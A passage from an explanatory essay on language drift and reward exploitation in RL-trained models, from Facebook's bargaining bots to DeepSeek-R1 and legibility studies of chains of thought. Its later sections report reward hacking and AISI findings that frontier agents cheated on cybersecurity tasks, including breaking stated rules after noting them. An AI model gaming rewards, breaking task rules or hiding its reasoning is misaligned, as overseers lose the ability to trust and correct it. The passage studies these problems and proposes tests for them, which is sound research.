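None of this would show whether the bot took the other side's beliefs into account. To test this, the researchers could let the partner see the bot's values in half the games and give the bot a signal whenever that happened. Feigning interest in the books can't fool a partner who knows that they're worthless to the bot. After enough training, though, a bot could learn to stop feigning interest whenever the signal appeared, without considering what the partner believed. New games would be more revealing if the bot learned in some other way that the partner knew its values, for example from a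 message saying "I saw your list, and the books are worth nothing to you."

If the bot dropped the feint the first time this happened, but kept it when the partner claimed only to have seen the number of books, that would be good evidence that it was tracking what the partner knew. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the 2017 bots learned all their English from conversations about dividing books, hats and balls, and might not have been able to use a sentence about what someone had seen.

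## Whether the same effects appear in larger systems

There are good reasons to doubt that either result applies to systems people use. Facebook's bots had a tiny vocabulary, and OpenAI's agents could do little except move, grip and lock things. Both problems were also easy to fix. Facebook stopped updating one bot and mixed in human examples, and OpenAI enclosed its arena. A large language model is trained on far more ordinary text before reinforcement learning begins, so its language may be harder to change. In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Liao and colleagues, people could still bargain with a model that had learned from its own games, which supports these doubts.

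### Richer bargaining and a translation game

He and colleagues tested whether a larger vocabulary would help. They had people haggle over 1,402 listings from the classified-ads site Craigslist and collected 6,682 conversations, which contained about five times as many different words as Facebook's. They then trained three bots that wrote word by word against a fixed partner, rewarding one for a good price, one for a fair price and one for a long conversation. The bot rewarded for a good price used three sentences for 81.6 per cent of its messages, and the other two never used more than three different sentences. People rated the good-price bot's human-likeness at 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for a bot trained only to imitate people.

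The team also built a bot that chose a type of move, such as proposing a price, and then looked up a suitable sentence from the human conversations. Reinforcement learning could change only the choice of move. The price-seeking version scored 2.8 for human-likeness, but it reached a deal in only 22 per cent of its conversations because it had learned to insist on its offer. Yarats and Lewis also separated intention from wording, and had more success in reducing repetition. Their bot repeated a message in 1 per cent of dialogues, compared with 12 per cent for a bot in which reinforcement learning could change everything, even though its training also included supervised updates.

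The 2017 explanation of the drift also involved two bots learning together. Lee, Cho and Kiela studied this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), using a game in which one network translates a French picture caption into English and a second translates that English into German. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption, and the second learned to raise that probability. Neither gained anything from good English, but the researchers had English captions to compare with the first network's English.

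The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores for joint learning are averages of three runs.

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Only the second network learns | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Both learn | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 26.88 | 21.63 |
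| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 27.87 | 23.65 |

When both networks learned, the German improved and the English score fell by more than half. The first network often dropped small words that did little to help the second, such as "to". It also tended to repeat the same word because it had no incentive to end a message, so the researchers had to cap the length. This could explain some of Alice's repetition of "to me", since Facebook's bots apparently had no reward for brevity either.

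In one run, the first network used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although nothing in its training data linked the two words. A reward for fluency made such swaps less common but did not eliminate them, since a sentence about a punk on a rock is still fluent English. Lee and colleagues saw no such swaps once they also rewarded messages that matched the picture. Both extra rewards helped keep the English readable and also improved the German.

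In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues found the same pattern with a different training method. The German score rose by 11.32 points and the English score fell by 10.2. They also tested a remedy much like Facebook's supervised updates. When they gave the human examples little weight, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Giving the examples more weight stopped the drift but made the German worse.

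The researchers' own remedy was to copy the network and train the copy, the "teacher", on the game for a while. The original network, the "student", then briefly imitated the teacher's messages, and the cycle began again. In most rounds the student produced more regular English than its teacher, probably because a short period of imitation passes on common patterns better than odd ones. The cycle raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score, but it held back the drift without removing its cause. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

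In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported weaknesses in both methods. Training that mixed in human examples could collapse in its late stages, and with the other method the student became worse at predicting human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Penalising distance from the original model

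Developers of large language models usually hold drift back with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They replaced the reward r with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the response, ρ is the original model and π is the model in training. If π gives a response the same probability as ρ does, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The penalty grows as π comes to favour a response that ρ would rarely have written. Its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

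The policy that scores best under this rule makes each response's probability proportional to ρ(y | x) × exp(r / β). Suppose a bot can ask for a ball in plain English or with an odd phrase that the original model was 1,000 times less likely to use. If both score 7.2 points, the odd phrase stays 1,000 times rarer, whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore prevents a wording from spreading by chance just because it scores as well as English. If the odd phrase scores 7.6 points, the result depends on β. With β at 0.5, the phrase is still about 450 times rarer than the English, but with β at 0.05, it becomes about three times as common.

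*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice the penalty applies to each word, while the score for the whole response usually comes at the end. Training can therefore discourage the particular words that have drifted, which Facebook's final score could not do. The penalty would also discourage translating the French *enfant* as "punk" instead of "child", because the original translator would rarely choose "punk".

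The conflict between reward and natural language remains, though. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the model move further from the original raised its reward but made its text less natural.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its mixed languages

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported drift in a model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the laboratory trained a reasoning model, which writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The first version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement alone, without first imitating worked solutions. It received a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

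For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training procedure calculated a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word in a correct answer gets the same positive weight, whether it is English or Chinese. Facebook's rule for updating its bots also didn't distinguish ordinary English from other wording.

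R1-Zero had no partner that could learn a private way of using words along with it. But it read its own earlier words as it wrote the next ones, using the same parameters for both. An odd usage could therefore become useful without a second model adapting to it, and Facebook's remedy of freezing the partner would have been impossible.

DeepSeek did use a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.001. By the formula above, an extra reward of about 0.007 would make a wording as common as one that had been 1,000 times more likely. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek rescaled its rewards. Every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, the team also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty could therefore slow the drift, but it applied only to drift since the last replacement.

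For the final R1, the team first trained the model to imitate thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target was English, a chain with 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones would score 0.9. The reward doesn't measure whether the words make sense together, so 100 English words in random order would score 1.

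To test the reward's effects, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. Language consistency declined steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made performance in coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people preferred the more readable output. Other models may not show the same loss. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on another small model in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and a similar reward restored it with no loss of accuracy.

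The finished R1 still sometimes mixed languages, according to Nature Asia's summary of the research. This suggests that drift is not always easy to fix, though occasional mixing is much milder than what happened to Facebook's bots.

### How readable the reasoning of newer models is

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, published in October 2026, contends that drift is increasing in the most advanced models. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer. R1-Zero was trained this way. According to the paper, imitation training keeps a model's reasoning close to human language, while a reward for the answer alone puts no pressure on how the reasoning is worded. The drift can change the meanings of words as well as the style.

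Researchers disagree about how much of models' chains of thought has become unreadable. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, evaluated 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters before giving a clear final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more readable. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 and R1-Zero were built from, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

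The odd text seemed useful, because accuracy fell heavily when models had only the legible parts of their reasoning to work from. But when Jose compared many answers to the same question, illegible reasoning had no real correlation with performance. The odd text may have arisen because the training rule reinforced words that merely happened to appear in successful answers, as it could have done with an accidental repetition by one of Facebook's bots. The drop in accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a model may do badly with interrupted text even if the missing words carried no information.

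Some of the illegible text may not have come from training. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of Jose's R1 experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original. The way a company runs a model can evidently make its reasoning seem much less legible, so a single measurement of a finished model is weak evidence of drift. DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence because it followed one model during training and changed only the reward.

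In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured whether the reasoning was useful to another reader. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave progressively longer portions to two much smaller models. If a smaller model could solve the problem after reading the first third, for example, that third contained either a useful explanation or the answer. The ranking changed little when the researchers excluded portions that already contained the answer.

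More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81 per cent, and came eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both at 70 per cent, came first and third. R1's high rank is surprising after Jose's results, and suggests that reasoning can look strange and still help a reader. The models differ in size, data and training, so the correlation doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the reasoning less helpful.

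Anthropic noted some increase in illegible thinking in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with its other recent models, according to *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* (2026). Most of it was highly compressed rather than impossible to understand. This compression resembles the notes people write for themselves, and it may have a different cause from R1-Zero's switches between languages.

Some researchers give up readable reasoning on purpose. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models trained to reason in an invented vocabulary of up to 512 symbols. Performance on three tests improved as the vocabulary grew, then levelled off and fell slightly. This text is even further from English than Alice's, but the designers chose it, so it isn't language drift in the sense of an unplanned change.

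### Exploiting a reward and breaking a stated rule

Large models also exploit errors in their rewards during training. For R1, DeepSeek trained a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would find helpful, on 66,000 pairs of answers. When the team used it for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so they used this type of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. Facebook's simulated partner also stood in for people. In both cases, the score against the stand-in kept improving after training had stopped improving what the designers wanted.

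Using real people as judges doesn't fully solve this. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, using 60,000 human comparisons. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the articles, and the judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that some judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading AI models on cybersecurity tasks, every one tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). AISI warned that more capable models could do more harm by cheating, even if they cheated no more often.

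Such findings depend on the definition of cheating. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It did not tell any model to cheat, and it used another AI model to look for cheating in the full record of each attempt. That monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower limits. NIST, the US standards agency, also looks for "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have. For example, an agent might look up a published fix for a software bug when the test is whether it can write one.

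Box surfing does not fit these definitions well, because the seekers had no written rules to break, whereas current agents do. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated exceptions as acceptable. Agents that do this are violating their instructions, not just exploiting a gap in what the designers wrote down.

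The gap may instead come from the agents' earlier training, if it rewarded completed tasks without checking how the agents had completed them. Surfing would then have a similar cause. But AISI tested models that were already trained, so its results don't show where the behaviour came from. A model might also have learned to take shortcuts by imitating people, or might have misjudged how far a rule applied.

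### Tests that could identify the cause

To find out whether rewards taught an agent to cheat, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on tasks with an exploitable fault, such as a program checker that accepts a faked result, and the other on the same tasks with the fault repaired. They would then give both copies new tasks with clearly stated rules. If only the first copy cheated more than the original model, the rewarded exploit would be the likely cause. If both cheated as often as the original model, the researchers would need to examine the data it had imitated or how it interpreted the rules.

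A similar experiment could measure how much a second learner adds to language drift. Researchers could train one large model on a cooperative task with a frozen partner, then repeat the training with a partner that also learns, keeping the reward and the KL penalty the same. They could run both versions again with a reward for consistent language. If the text drifted equally with either partner, the missing reward for language would be enough to explain the drift. The translation game comes closest among the follow-up studies, but its researchers froze the network that wrote the English instead of the one that read it.

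For reasoning models, the order of events during training matters most. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports early experiments that varied the KL penalty, the length limit and the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. In several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, models gave accurate answers but used nonsensical words in their reasoning. Researchers could save such a model at regular intervals during training and test each saved version by replacing the strange words with plain paraphrases or with meaningless filler of the same length. If paraphrases preserved the accuracy and filler reduced it, the words would have gained a usable meaning. If filler worked just as well, they would be closer to an accident that training had failed to remove.

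Testing this in hide-and-seek would require agents that already know about objects, such as those in the *AgentGarten* replication. Researchers could lock the ramps at the edge of the arena, keep OpenAI's original movement rule and see whether the seekers try riding a box. A control group would play under a rule that lets agents push themselves only while touching the floor. If seekers in the first group began riding boxes within a few dozen games, prior knowledge would have replaced most of the search that OpenAI's agents needed.
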